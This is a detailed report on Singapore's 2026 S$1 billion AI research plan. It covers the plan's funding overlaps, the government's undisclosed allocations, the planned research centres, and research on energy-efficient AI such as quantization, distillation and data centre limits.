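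Spending is also unlikely to be an even S$200 million a year. New centres have to find directors and hire staff before they can spend much, and grant competitions take months. Spending will probably start low and peak towards the end of the period, with some of it coming after 2030.

### What happened to 2024

The first round ended in 2023 and the second starts in 2025. The government did not explain the gap when it announced the plan.

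Researchers had funding in 2024. The February Budget added S$3 billion to RIE2025 for priorities that included the digital economy, according to PwC's *Everything about business* (2024). The projects from AI Singapore's 2022 call began on 1 April, and the government announced AI for Science in October.

The dates most likely refer to when the government committed the money. Grants it had committed by the end of 2023 could pay for several more years of work while officials were still drafting the new plan. If the first round's S$500 million had to last through 2024, it came to about S$83 million a year, and the new rate is 2.4 times as high.

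### Other sums that look like this one

The research money is most easily confused with an earlier S$1 billion pledge. In his Budget speech of 16 February 2024, Wong, then deputy prime minister and finance minister, promised more than S$1 billion over five years for "AI compute, talent, and industry development" ("compute" means computing power), TechNode Global reported. The 2026 commitment is also for more than S$1 billion over five years, and the two periods overlap by about four years.

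Two weeks later, MDDI's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) initiatives launched to uplift Singapore’s economic potential* (2024) gave some details. Up to S$500 million would go to high-performance computing, more than S$20 million to scholarships and overseas internships, and S$7 million to a shortened master's degree for future AI researchers. Press reports at the time, including one that Singapore's investment agency, the Economic Development Board, republished as *Singapore goes full throttle on AI to secure future for workforce*, presented these amounts as a breakdown of the 2024 S$1 billion. The S$500 million for computing is therefore part of the 2024 sum and should not be added to it.

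The ministry planned to use that money to buy or lease graphics processors, the chips on which most AI models run, and to give companies and public bodies access to them. Teo included chip design among the subjects of the 2026 research, but she did not name buying chips as one of its purposes. Researchers in the new centres will need a lot of computing power and may well use machines paid for from the 2024 budget.

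Both plans include scholarships for AI students and the AI Visiting Professorship, which brings leading foreign researchers into projects with colleagues in Singapore. The ministry launched the professorship in 2024 and planned a first group of five over five years, each of whom would spend at least a fifth of their working time on the collaboration. By January 2026 it had made eight awards, and Lee Li Ying lists the scheme among the things the new S$1 billion will support. The government may have moved the scheme from one budget to the other, or may be paying for it from both.

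The two announcements probably share little funding. The ministry did not give a budget for the professorships, but the other talent schemes it priced in 2024 came to about S$27 million, compared with S$500 million for computing. Together, the two announcements come to close to S$2 billion.

Help for companies is easier to separate from research. In the parliamentary debate on her ministry's budget, Teo (2026) presented a National AI Impact Programme to help 10,000 local companies use AI over three years (*Speech by Minister Josephine Teo at the Committee of Supply Debate 2026*). One of her examples was Durian Memories, a fruit shop in Ang Mo Kio that had been losing sales because nobody was free to answer customers. It installed a chatbot, and its peak sales rose by 30%. The government will widen the range of such ready-made tools that small firms can buy with a grant.

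The government uses similar terms for workforce training and research training, which blurs the difference between them. Teo also promised to help 100,000 workers become "AI Bilingual", starting with accountants and lawyers. The NAIRD Plan uses almost the same phrase for researchers who know both AI and another scientific field. An accountant who learns to use AI on company filings needs very different training from a chemist who designs new models for proteins, and the two kinds of training are funded from different budgets.

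In October 2026, the government announced more than S$45 million to help manufacturers adopt AI for tasks such as production scheduling and predicting when machines will fail (CNA, *More than S$45 million set aside to help Singapore manufacturers adopt AI*, 2026). It also announced S$150 million for a platform that uses AI to discover new materials (Cher, *Singapore invests S$150 million in AI-driven materials discovery*, 2026). The platform is the kind of applied AI research the NAIRD Plan is meant to fund, so the S$150 million could be part of the S$1 billion, but it could also be a separate investment.

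| Amount | Years | Purpose | Source | Overlap with the 2026 S$1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than S$500 million | 2019–2023 | First round of AI research | Lee Li Ying | Unlikely |
| S$180 million | RIE2025 (2021–2025) | AI research and joint projects with industry | MDDI | Possible, if some was left in 2025 |
| More than S$1 billion | Five years from 2024 | Computing, talent and industry | TechNode Global | Possible for professorships and scholarships |
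| Up to S$500 million | From 2024 | Computing; part of the row above | MDDI | Unlikely |
| S$120 million | Announced in 2024 | AI for Science | National Research Foundation | Likely |
| S$150 million | Announced in 2026 | AI for discovering materials | Cher | Possible |
| More than S$45 million | Announced in 2026 | AI tools for manufacturers | CNA | Unlikely |

### What the government has not published

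On 24 February 2026, He Ting Ru asked how the government would divide the S$1 billion among fundamental research, applied research and talent, and on what principles. MDDI (2026) replied in writing that "we generally do not disclose precise allocations", so that it could respond to new opportunities and needs. It said it would rely on experts and sound procedures to make the decisions.

The ministry said the principles behind the funding were to sustain long-term investment, create value in high-impact areas, and keep Singapore's research and talent globally competitive. The December press release used nearly the same words for the aims of RIE2030 as a whole. These aims apply equally to semiconductors or cancer research, and they do not help decide whether the next S$10 million should go to a theorist, a factory project or twenty doctoral students.

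The ministry could have published starting amounts for AI and still moved money later. The National Research Foundation did this for semiconductors, transport, ageing and decarbonisation, noting that its budget could change. It also published the project limits for a new S$300 million grant for bringing research to market, which are S$2 million, or S$3 million with an approved partner. There is still a reasonable case for keeping the AI split flexible, because AI changes quickly and a division fixed in January 2026 could look unwise by 2028. A published budget for each centre might also weaken the government's position when it negotiates with the famous scientists it hopes will lead the centres.

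The government has also not given a budget for each research centre or a yearly spending schedule. On 12 February, Gerald Giam, also of the Workers' Party, asked a broader question about projected spending on an "AI-empowered economy" (MDDI, 2026). In the budget debate on 2 March, Teo mentioned the research plan once, as a source of work on energy-efficient AI, and gave no figure for it. The full RIE2030 plan in August contained no breakdown either.

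Without a starting split, outsiders will find it hard to tell later whether money has moved from long-term science to projects with quicker results, which could happen because Singapore's funders have favoured such projects in the past. The lack of a split also makes the size of the centres very uncertain. Lee Li Ying reported that there will be fewer of them than the 60 or so company AI centres, and that each will get a larger investment. Suppose the government opened one centre for each of its four priority areas. If half of the S$1 billion went to them, each would get S$125 million, or S$25 million a year. If a fifth went to them, each would get S$10 million a year, which is still ten times the yearly value of AI Singapore's largest project grants.

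## The new AI research centres

Teo promised that public research institutions would host the new AI research centres. Each will bring established and younger researchers together to work on what Teo called "long-term, difficult questions". The centres are expected to work with partners in Singapore and abroad and to share their discoveries openly.

A three-year grant favours questions that a professor can answer in three years, with staff who leave when the money ends. A centre can keep a group together for longer and employ software engineers whom no single project could afford. Open publication helps centres recruit, because academics build their careers on published work. It also lets a company in California use a centre's results as easily as a company in Singapore can. Teo accepted this as a contribution to the world's shared knowledge.

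The National Research Foundation wants "globally leading AI researchers" to run the centres, and hopes these leaders will attract other good researchers and train younger ones. In its May 2026 strategy update, the Singapore Government wrote that the centres would "concentrate national efforts and talent".

The government has not published the rules on who will own the results. In Singapore, as in most countries, the institution that does publicly funded research normally owns the results. Even if a university publishes a method, it can still hold a patent on it or charge for the software.

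### Company centres and sector centres

The AI research centres are separate from the "AI Centres of Excellence" that companies have set up in Singapore, which numbered more than 60 in January 2026 and more than 70 by May. Companies run these centres, with government help, to build or apply AI for their own business or their customers.

Sea, the Singaporean group that owns the shopping site Shopee, opened an AI research centre in the second quarter of 2026. According to EDB's *The latest in Singapore's AI scene that businesses should know* (2026), it had support from Digital Industry Singapore, a government office that works with technology companies. Sea expects the centre to need at least 100 people in research, engineering and product development over three years. Their work includes improving Sea's own language models, which Shopee already uses for search recommendations, advertising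 and customer service. Sea therefore has a commercial reason to keep the results to itself. Neither Sea's share of the cost nor the government's is public.

Each sector centre serves a whole industry. The manufacturing centre, AIMfg, opened in September 2024 at A*STAR's Advanced Remanufacturing and Technology Centre and had supported nearly 30 firms by May 2026. A*STAR's engineers helped one of them, the precision plastic parts maker Sunningdale Tech, build an AI inspection system to find faulty parts better. Early trials suggested savings of more than S$150,000 a year for each product. AIMfg also develops models that many factories can use, such as one that predicts when rotating machinery will need repair. A second sector centre, for construction and building management, opened in February 2026 at the Singapore University of Technology and Design.

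| | AI research centre | Company AI centre | Sector AI centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host | University or public research institute | Company | University or public research institute |
| Who pays | Government | Company, with government support | Government and industry partners; shares not published |
| Purpose | Long-term questions about AI | The company's products, services or operations | Problems common to one industry |
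| Results | To be shared openly | Normally the company's own | Some models shared across the industry |
| Example | None yet | Sea | AIMfg |

Some company laboratories do the kind of work the government wants from the research centres. In 2026 NVIDIA chose Singapore for its second Asia-Pacific research laboratory, which will study robots and more efficient computing with local universities. Google DeepMind and Microsoft Research Asia also have laboratories there. In August the National University of Singapore and the chip maker STMicroelectronics opened a joint four-year laboratory to develop hardware and software that let a small device run AI itself instead of relying on a distant data centre (Xinhua, *National University of Singapore, STMicroelectronics launch lab on edge AI*, 2026).

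These laboratories could be useful partners for the research centres, and having several of them makes Singapore more attractive to scientists considering a move. They will also compete with the centres for researchers. Universities can rarely match the salaries at NVIDIA or Google, so public centres have to offer something else, such as the freedom to choose research topics and the right to publish results.

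### What the centres will study

The government has published its priorities for the centres several times in 2026, and the lists differ.

| Subject | January: research plan | May: strategy update | August: RIE2030 plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible AI | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Resource-efficient AI | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Emerging methods | Yes | Yes, including agentic, embodied and physical AI | Yes |
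| General-purpose AI | Yes | Not listed | Yes |

Two of the terms are less vague than the others. Responsible AI includes work on chatbots that will not help people produce harmful content, and resource-efficient AI includes work on models that give equally good answers with a fraction of the electricity.

General-purpose AI can handle many kinds of tasks across different fields. Lee Li Ying gives the example of a drug-development system that reads research papers and analyses proteins. The program SELENA+, by contrast, can only do eye screening.

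"Emerging methods" means new ways of building AI, and which methods count as emerging will change as the field does. An agentic system takes a goal, plans a series of steps and carries them out with tools such as a web browser or a code editor. Researchers at the National University of Singapore built one called AutoCodeRover, which repairs faults in software. The Swiss company Sonar bought it in 2025 and built on it to make a product that finds and fixes problems in customers' code.

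Embodied AI works through a machine that can sense its surroundings and act on them, such as a robot, a vehicle or a drone. A delivery robot, for example, has to recognise a kerb and get over it without spilling the food. In Punggol, in north-east Singapore, eight companies are leading an effort to use robots for cleaning, patrols and food delivery, according to The Straits Times' *Work on sector-wide AI projects has begun, starting with aviation sector* (2026).

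Physical AI overlaps with this, and the government has not explained the difference. Teo used the term for simulations that help a factory redesign its processes, and in the same passage mentioned digital twins, which are detailed computer models of real equipment. An engineer can use one to predict how a machine will wear out, which requires an understanding of the physical world but no robot.

The absence of general-purpose AI from the May list does not show that Singapore had given up on it. The government introduced each list with "such as", so none of them was complete. The National Research Foundation included general-purpose AI again in its August plan, in almost the same words that the Ministry of Digital Development and Information had used in January. Elsewhere in the plan, the foundation named only responsible and resource-efficient AI as examples of the centres' subjects.

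The subjects also overlap so much that changing a label does not necessarily change the research. A large language model that controls a warehouse robot is general-purpose, agentic and embodied at once. The May update does show a growing interest in robots and machinery. It set out the government's plans to bring AI into manufacturing and transport, where such research would be most useful, and NVIDIA's laboratory was announced at about the same time.

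Responsible AI and resource-efficient AI appear in every version, so they are the most likely subjects for the first centres. The May update also included work for the centres in its chapters on computing and on public trust, where it mentioned research on AI safety and security. General-purpose AI is the hardest priority to build a centre around because the largest companies spend far more on it than the budget for Singapore's whole research plan. A public centre would need to find a part of the problem that those companies have neglected.

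### The quantum precedent

Singapore's National Research Foundation and education ministry created five earlier Research Centres of Excellence between 2007 and 2011, on quantum technology, cancer, earthquakes and other natural hazards, the mechanics of living cells, and communities of microbes. Universities proposed the centres, and a council of international academics helped assess the proposals.

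The Centre for Quantum Technologies at the National University of Singapore came first, in December 2007. Its founding director was Artur Ekert, a physicist who had helped invent quantum cryptography. The centre grew out of a group that had worked on the subject in Singapore since 1998. It received S$158 million in core funding for up to ten years. Core funding pays for the centre as a whole, so the director could hire people and change direction without applying for a new grant each time. A governing board oversaw the centre, and a board of outside scientists advised on its research.

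In 2019 the centre's researchers put a satellite about the size of a shoebox into orbit and used it to produce entangled pairs of photons, a step towards secure communication by satellite. People from the centre founded companies, including SpeQtral, which works on quantum communication, and Entropica Labs, which writes software for quantum computers. The centre has also run a national quantum computing programme with A*STAR and the national supercomputing centre since 2021.

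The government continued to fund the centre after its original ten years and in 2024 expanded it into a national centre with researchers at several institutions. The National Research Foundation plans to keep investing in it under RIE2030 and credits it with attracting leading quantum scientists from around the world.

This precedent is encouraging, but it is also the best case. Quantum technology became a national priority, which made it much easier to justify more money when the first grant ran out. Few companies were trying to hire quantum physicists in 2007, whereas a new AI centre has to recruit in one of the world's most competitive labour markets, against companies with laboratories a few kilometres away.

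The AI centres share the older centres' name, their public hosts and their reliance on a prominent scientist. The government has not said whether they will also get core funding for up to ten years, or who will review them. Their money is in a different part of the budget, the Smart Nation and Digital Economy domain. The government also announced the priority subjects before any university had publicly proposed a centre. The S$1 billion covers only the period to 2030. A centre that opens in 2027 could be only three years old when the money ends, so a ten-year commitment would depend on the research plan that follows RIE2030.

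The quantum centre's core funding averaged about S$16 million a year. Four AI centres funded at that rate would cost S$63 million a year, just under a third of the new plan's average annual spending. They could cost more, because prices have risen since 2007 and AI research requires expensive computing as well as salaries.

### Where the centres stood in December 2026

By early December 2026, more than ten months after Teo's speech, the government had not published a call for proposals or announced a host, director, budget or opening date for any AI research centre. Its last official statement about the centres was the RIE2030 plan of 31 August, in which the National Research Foundation still wrote that they "will be established".

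Several other announcements in 2026 are separate from the centres. The foundation launched eight AI for Science projects in June (NRF, 2026), but these are single research projects. Marvel-AI, the S$150 million materials platform from October, will cover four classes of material, with uses including energy and chemicals. Cher does not describe it as one of the promised centres.

AI Singapore also got a new executive chairman on 1 July, Christian Wolfrum, the provost of Nanyang Technological University. He was previously vice president for research at the Swiss university ETH Zurich and closely involved in setting up Switzerland's national AI institute. That experience would be useful in starting the centres. When MDDI announced the appointment, it gave AI Singapore a larger role in delivering the research plan but did not mention the centres. Wolfrum's own statement was mostly about industry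 and included the line "Research without industry impact is incomplete".

Other countries have got further with similar plans. Ireland has named the director and the leading universities of Rinn AI, its new national AI centre, which replaces two earlier ones, according to Engineers Ireland's *DCU to co-lead 120m national research centre for data and AI*. In Britain, the public research funder UKRI has launched two laboratories for fundamental AI research. University College London leads one, and each has £2 million set aside for at least ten doctoral students.

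Singapore's delay is not yet alarming, because AI Singapore needed almost sixteen months to start ordinary project grants after announcing them, and persuading a leading scientist to move a laboratory across the world can take longer. Negotiations may be under way in private. The National Research Foundation says it is making it easier for institutions to compete for such scientists and act quickly, which suggests that recruitment has been too slow. But if a centre starts work at the end of 2027 and the plan's funding period closes in March 2030, it will have a little over two years for questions that Teo described as long-term.

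### A few centres or many grants?

Singapore could have spent all its fundamental research money on competitive grants to individual teams, as it has already done a good deal. In 2023, for example, AI Singapore awarded S$20 million through two grant calls, on reliable AI and materials discovery, according to SUTD's *AI Singapore Awards S$20M in Research Funds*. That sum would run one centre for about fifteen months at the quantum centre's rate of spending.

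Research on funding mostly favours spreading money among more researchers. In *Big Science vs. Little Science* (2013), Jean-Michel Fortin and David Currie compared the grants of Canadian researchers in biology and chemistry with the number and influence of their papers. Researchers with more money produced more, but larger grants bought less impact per dollar. In *Concentration or Dispersal of Research Funding?* (2020), Kaare Aagaard and colleagues reviewed 92 papers and reached a similar conclusion. Many of the studies found that returns levelled off or fell as grants got larger.

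One likely reason is that a successful professor has less time to supervise the people a second million dollars would pay for. The same money could give a younger researcher a first laboratory. Spreading money also reduces risk, because nobody knows in advance which approach to a problem like energy use will work.

Smaller teams may also be better at finding new directions. Lingfei Wu, Dashun Wang and James Evans studied more than 65 million papers, patents and software projects in *Large Teams Develop and Small Teams Disrupt Science and Technology* (2019). They counted a paper as disruptive if later work cited it but not the older papers it built on, a sign that it had replaced them. Small teams produced more disruptive work, and large teams more often developed existing ideas. A research centre can contain many small teams, however, and whether these work independently depends on how much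 freedom the director gives them.

The best evidence for the centres concerns the time and freedom they could give researchers, more than their size. In *Incentives and Creativity* (2011), Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Gustavo Manso studied American biologists funded by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute. This private foundation funds people instead of particular projects, gives them several years, tolerates early failure and lets them change direction. The biologists it funded produced far more highly cited papers than similarly accomplished scientists on ordinary government grants, and also more papers that attracted little attention. A centre with secure core funding could offer the same conditions, but so could a long personal grant, which wouldn't require a building or a director.

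Singapore has some evidence of its own in favour of personal grants. The National Research Foundation reports that recipients of its fellowships and investigatorships had two to three times the scientific impact of their peers. It chose them for their unusual promise, so some of that difference would have existed without the money. The foundation plans to expand both schemes under RIE2030.

These findings do not apply straightforwardly to AI. Most come from biology, chemistry or science as a whole, where a small group can often do excellent work with modest equipment. An AI group may need hundreds of processors for weeks to test whether an idea works on a large model, along with engineers to keep them running. If ten groups split the money equally, each might have too little to run the experiment. Some research on efficient AI needs this scale, but theorists can often work with almost no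 equipment. Sharing computers through a national facility would solve part of the problem without putting all the researchers in a few centres.

The way the money is divided also doesn't determine how free researchers are to follow their curiosity. Times Higher Education's *Ireland invests €460m in new industry-focused research centres* reports that Ireland funded these centres while more than 2,000 academics signed an open letter against parts of its wider research strategy, including the focus on research with commercial uses. A Singaporean centre could face the same pressure to do commercial research, particularly if its funding comes up for renewal after only two or three years.

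The National Research Foundation plans to fund both large centres and grants for individuals and teams. That is sensible, and research on funding suggests limiting the centres' share. The case for a centre is strongest where the work needs shared computing, permanent engineers and many years, and where an outstanding leader is available. If Singapore can find only two such leaders by 2028, it would probably do better to open two centres and spend the rest of the money on grants than to open four on schedule.

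## Research on AI that needs less energy and computing

Resource-efficient AI is a likely subject for one of the first research centres because Singapore is already short of the land and the large amounts of electricity that data centres need. These buildings house the servers behind AI and other online services. Singapore has less than half the area of Greater London. It generates most of its electricity from gas imported from Malaysia and Indonesia and produces very little renewable power, according to ITPro's *Why Singapore stopped building data centres*. It has also committed to net-zero emissions by 2050.

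### How much room is left for data centres

Singapore had about 1,000 megawatts (MW) of data centre capacity in 2021, according to a minister's reply in the Leader of the Opposition's *Steps to Reduce Carbon Footprint of Data Centres in Singapore* (2022). By September 2026 it had more than 1,600 MW, according to MDDI's *New Digital Infrastructure Bill To Strengthen The Foundations For Singapore's Digital Economy* (2026). The newer figure includes 200 MW that the government awarded only in August (Lee Li Ying, *Major data centres to meet strict security, resilience rules*, 2026). Singapore has more capacity per person than Australia, China, Japan, South Korea or Britain, according to the *Green Data Centre Roadmap* (2024) by the industry's regulator, the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA).

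Capacity is the most power the computers can draw, and they normally draw less. MCI (2021), as MDDI was then called, reported that data centres used 2.75 terawatt-hours in 2019, or 5.3% of Singapore's electricity, and 3.40 terawatt-hours in 2020, or about 7%. The 2020 figure is equivalent to an average of less than 400 MW. The 7% appears to be the latest official share, although capacity has grown by about 40% since 2021.

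In January 2025 He Ting Ru asked what data centres' share of electricity consumption would be as their capacity grew. Gan (2025), in *Written reply to PQ on Electricity consumption when data centres' capacities rise*, gave no percentage, saying only that the growth was in line with national emissions peaking in 2028. Eco-Business' *How can Singapore's digital services be greener?* cites a projection of 12% by 2030. ITPro mentions an earlier government projection, from 2015, that the share would reach 12% by 2020, but the actual share that year was about 7%.

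The government stopped data centre growth for three years from 2019 while it worked out how to manage that growth. The May 2024 roadmap provided for at least 300 MW of new capacity in the near term. Another 200 MW was for operators that use green energy, according to EDB's *Singapore to expand data centre capacity by at least one third*. In January 2026 Teo spoke of "headroom for up to 50% growth". She did not give a starting point, but if it was 1,400 MW, 50% growth would add 700 MW, which is 200 MW more than the roadmap's two amounts combined. MDDI (2026) told Parliament in March that there was no fixed upper limit, and that growth had to stay within the country's resources and climate commitments.

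Operators submitted more than 20 proposals for this capacity in the latest round, and four companies provisionally received 50 MW each, according to EDB's *Four Data Centre Proposals Selected as Part of Second Data Centre Call for Application* (2026). All four will build on Jurong Island, an industrial area off the south-west coast, and have promised to run more than half of their capacity on green energy. The government will consider another round in 18 to 24 months.

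IMDA's main target in the roadmap is for every data centre to reach a power usage effectiveness (PUE) of 1.3 or better at full load within ten years. PUE is the total electricity a data centre uses divided by the electricity its computers use. At a PUE of 1.5, cooling and other building systems use half a unit for every unit that goes into computing. Going from 1.5 to 1.3 saves 13% of the electricity for the same computing. Operators can get some of this saving simply by letting the rooms get warmer, since each degree saves 2% to 5% of the cooling energy. Under a law that Parliament passed on 7 October 2026, data centres of 3 MW and above will have to meet PUE limits, which the government has yet to set.

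At a PUE of 1.3, about 77% of a data centre's electricity already goes to the computers, so even perfect cooling would save less than a quarter of the total. IMDA acknowledges that PUE doesn't measure how much useful work the computers do with that electricity. A 2025 national standard for servers and other equipment aims to cut the electricity they use by at least 30%, according to IMDA's *Green Data Centre (DC) Roadmap* web page. The research plan also looks for savings in the AI itself, and Teo named chips, models and applications as places to find them.

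### Where the savings come from

#### Chips

A chip that runs a language model spends much of its energy moving numbers. The Stanford engineer Mark Horowitz estimated in *Computing's Energy Problem* (2014) that fetching a number from a separate memory chip takes more than a hundred times as much energy as multiplying it. Some low-power designs therefore put memory close to the arithmetic circuits, or do some of the arithmetic inside the memory. Others use circuits that are smaller and need less power because they work only with small, imprecise numbers. Neuromorphic chips imitate nerve cells and are active only when a signal arrives.

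#### Models

Quantization stores a model's parameters in fewer bits. Developers usually store each parameter in 16 bits, which allows 65,536 different values, whereas 4 bits allow only 16. The software divides the parameters into groups of, say, 128 and chooses a scale for each group so that the 16 values cover its range. If the values are 0.1 apart, the software stores a parameter of 0.33 as 3 and reads it back as 0.3. This rounding makes each parameter slightly wrong, but the model adds up thousands of products at every step, and many of the errors cancel out.

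Distillation trains a small model on the outputs of a large one. The large model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which gives the small model more information than the correct answer alone. If the large model gives "doctor" 60% and "nurse" 30%, the small one learns that the two words are close alternatives. AI Singapore used a form of distillation for SEA-LION version 4.8. The large model uses a lot of energy during training, but afterwards only the small one has to run.

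A mixture-of-experts model saves computing by using only some of its parameters for each token. Parts of the network are divided into many smaller networks, called experts, and a router scores the experts and sends each token to the few with the highest scores. SEA-LION 4.8 uses this design, which cuts its arithmetic by around 90% but does not reduce the memory it needs, because the next token may use different experts. At 16 bits each, the 120 billion parameters of the larger version take up 240 gigabytes (GB).

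Standard attention, the part of a model that relates words to each other, compares each token with all the tokens before it, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the number of comparisons. A text of 128,000 tokens needs about 8 billion in each layer. Comparing each token with only the last 1,024 reduces that to about 130 million. The model may then miss a connection between the first page and the last, so designers usually keep full attention in some layers. Google's Gemma 3, for example, has one such layer for every five limited to recent tokens.

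#### Applications

A chatbot or translation service can also send easy requests to a small model and keep the large one for hard requests. If the small model uses a tenth of the energy and can handle 70% of requests, the service needs 37% of the energy it would use if every request went to the large model. It is hard to know in advance which requests are easy. In *RouteLLM* (2024), Isaac Ong and colleagues trained a router to choose the model for each request, using people's preferences between pairs of answers. In some tests it more than halved the cost without lowering quality. A router that misjudges a request can waste energy, because users often ask again after a poor answer.

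### One model at 16 bits and at 4

AI Singapore built one of its SEA-LION models on the 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, which needs 54 GB of memory at 16 bits, or two bytes, per parameter. Quantizing it to 4 bits reduces that to 13.5 GB, plus a little for the scaling factors. Google's own 4-bit version takes 14.1 GB.

The full version needs a data centre chip such as NVIDIA's H100, which has 80 GB of memory. The 4-bit version fits on a 24 GB gaming card, such as NVIDIA's RTX 4090, with some room left for the text the model is processing. To write one token for one user, the chip has to read every parameter from memory, so memory speed limits how fast it can answer. The table gives a rough calculation for a 500-token answer, based on each chip's maximum memory speed and rated power.

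| Chip and precision | Memory for parameters | Time | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100, 16 bits | 54 GB | 8.1 seconds | 1.6 watt-hours |
| H100, 4 bits | 13.5 GB | 2.0 seconds | 0.4 watt-hours |
| RTX 4090, 4 bits | 13.5 GB | 6.7 seconds | 0.8 watt-hours |

On the same chip, the 4-bit model uses a quarter of the energy. The gaming card is far cheaper to buy than the H100 but uses about twice as much energy per answer at 4 bits. Real savings are usually smaller than those in the table. Converting the 4-bit numbers back takes some computation, and a busy service answers many users at once, reading the parameters once to produce a token for each of them. With enough users, arithmetic becomes the limit, and storing the parameters in 4 bits does little to reduce the arithmetic.

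Storing a model's numbers at lower precision reduces its accuracy only slightly on most tests. Eldar Kurtic and colleagues ran more than 500,000 evaluations of Meta's Llama 3.1 models for *"Give Me BF16 or Give Me Death"?* (2025). Carefully tuned 8-bit integer versions lost 1% to 3% in accuracy, and versions with 4-bit parameters did about as well.

The loss may be greater for Southeast Asian languages. Kelly Marchisio and colleagues found in *How Does Quantization Affect Multilingual LLMs?* (2024) that performance fell most in languages with non-Latin scripts. In Japanese, automatic tests showed an average drop of 1.7%, but human evaluators found a 16% drop on realistic requests. A hospital in Bangkok or Phnom Penh that chose a 4-bit model based on English scores could get a noticeably worse system than it expected.

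### Recent work in Singapore

Researchers in Singapore were working on these problems before the new plan. At NUS, Mario Lanza's group studied how to simplify neuromorphic chips. Existing ones need at least 18 transistors for each artificial nerve cell and six for each connection. In *Synaptic and neural behaviours in a standard silicon transistor* (2025), Sebastian Pazos, Lanza and colleagues showed that one ordinary transistor can do either job if its electrical connections are set in an unusual way. With a second transistor, they built a cell that can switch between the two roles. Every cell they tested worked, and chip factories can already make them. But these were single cells and small circuits, still far from a chip that can run a useful AI model.

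Another NUS group, under Xinchao Wang, works on controlling the length of models' reasoning. Many recent models write out long chains of reasoning before they reply, and every extra token uses energy. In *CoT-Valve* (2025), Xinyin Ma and colleagues found a direction in which they could shift a model's parameters to make its reasoning shorter or longer. When they applied this to QwQ-32B-Preview, an open model from Alibaba, its average reasoning on a set of school mathematics problems fell from 741 tokens to 225, while accuracy fell from 95.07% to 94.92%. On harder competition problems, the reasoning fell from 6,827 tokens to 4,629, and the model got one more answer wrong.

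The same group's *Thinkless* (Fang, Ma and Wang, 2025) trains a model to choose between a short answer and long reasoning, and to mark its choice at the start of each reply. In training, a correct short answer earned slightly more reward than a correct long one, and a wrong answer earned a penalty, so the model learned to reason at length only when it needed to. This cut the use of long reasoning by 50% to 90% on several mathematics tests. The model was small, with 1.5 billion parameters, and mathematics suits the method because a computer can check the answers. It is harder to train a model this way to use long reasoning only on the legal questions that need it.

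In August 2026, NUS and STMicroelectronics opened a laboratory that combines several of these approaches. According to Xinhua, its staff will work on algorithms, accelerator chips, low-power memory, circuits and applications, including robots. Processing data on the robot shortens its response time and keeps personal data off remote servers. The partners have not announced results.

NUS is preparing more proposals. The NUS Artificial Intelligence Institute's *Seed Grant Call* for 2026 lists resource-efficient AI among its subjects and offers up to S$250,000 for up to two years. Winners must then seek outside funding worth at least ten times their grant, so the scheme could produce several applications for S$2.5 million each at about the time the new centres are hiring.

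### What can public research add?

Companies that run large AI services pay for their electricity, and they have been cutting energy use quickly without public money. Google reported in *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (2025) that the energy for a typical text request to its Gemini assistant had fallen by a factor of 33 in a year, to 0.24 watt-hours. A university group in Singapore cannot compete directly with Google, which can test a change on millions of requests and design its own chips to match its models.

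Universities and public institutes have produced some of the most widely used methods in this field. Researchers at Stanford led the work on FlashAttention (2022), which speeds up attention by moving less data between a chip's slow and fast memory. GPTQ (2022), which made it practical to quantize very large models to 4 bits, came mainly from Austria's public research institute ISTA. A group at Berkeley developed PagedAttention (2023), a way of managing memory that let a server handle two to four times as many requests. These teams published their methods and code, and companies adopted them within months. None of the teams had to train a giant model, so similar work is within Singapore's reach.

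Public money is also useful where companies have little to gain, such as in cooling data centres in a hot, humid climate and supporting regional languages. NUS and NTU have operated a 500-kilowatt test site for tropical cooling since 2023. In language research, the extra tokens that NVIDIA's tokenizer needs for Khmer, for example, also use energy. This affects a small part of a global company's business but nearly every request to services in Cambodia. Testing which quantized models still work well in Thai or Tamil would be inexpensive, and it would suit AI Singapore, which already has the tests and the native speakers.

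IMDA's Green Computing Funding Initiative, which set aside S$30 million in 2024 for research on energy-efficient software, was similarly limited to needs that commercial products did not meet. The government has not set such a condition for resource-efficient AI under the new plan. Doing so would be sensible, because a centre that tried to make general chatbots cheaper would probably repeat work that Google and its competitors do anyway.

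### Cheaper AI and the rebound effect

When something takes less energy to run, people tend to use it more, and this can cancel part or all of the saving. Economists call this the rebound effect. Suppose a new method cuts the energy per answer by 75%. If people then ask twice as many questions, total energy falls by 50% instead of 75%. If they ask five times as many, the total rises by 25%.

Efficiency gains nearly kept pace with demand for data centres' computing from 2010 to 2018, but they have not since generative AI spread. Eric Masanet and colleagues estimated in *Recalibrating global data center energy-use estimates* (2020) that the world's data centres did 550% more computing work in 2018 than in 2010 but used only about 6% more energy. Google's data centres used 27% more electricity in 2024 than in 2023, even as each request was becoming much cheaper to answer. Lower costs did not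 necessarily cause this growth, since better models would have attracted users anyway.

Singapore's own figures have the same limitation. In its May 2026 update, the Singapore Government reported that the cost of using AI had fallen dramatically and that the share of small and medium-sized firms using AI rose from 4.2% in 2023 to 14.5% in 2024. Lower prices presumably helped, but so did subsidies and extensive publicity.

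In March 2026, Dennis Tan, an opposition member of parliament, raised the rebound effect and asked whether the government would make developers of large AI models disclose their energy use. MDDI (2026) replied that resource-efficient AI was a research priority and that there was not yet an internationally recognised standard for energy-efficient AI software. It did not estimate the size of the effect or commit to requiring disclosure.

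In Singapore the effect would probably take an unusual form, because the government controls how much data centre capacity companies can build. If an operator with 50 MW halves the energy each answer needs, it can sell twice as many answers from the same building, and with demand this strong it probably will. The country's electricity use would then hardly change. Efficiency research would let Singapore do more computing within its limits, which is valuable to a country that wants to be an AI hub, but emissions would be held down mainly by the limits. Those limits could change, since MDDI (2026) told Parliament in September that it would keep reviewing the need for more capacity, and a thriving AI industry would be a strong argument for allowing it.

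### The comparison with water

Teo said Singapore's handling of its water shortage had inspired the plan for efficient AI. Singapore has few natural sources of fresh water and has long imported it from Malaysia. Decades of research helped it build its own supply, including NEWater, waste water purified to drinking standard. Singaporean companies now sell water technology abroad. Wateroam, for example, makes portable filters that relief workers have used in Cambodia, Indonesia and Nepal. NEWater also supports the AI industry by supplying most of the water that data centres use, according to Fu (2026), *Written Reply to Parliamentary Question on Data Centres' Use of Fresh Water*.

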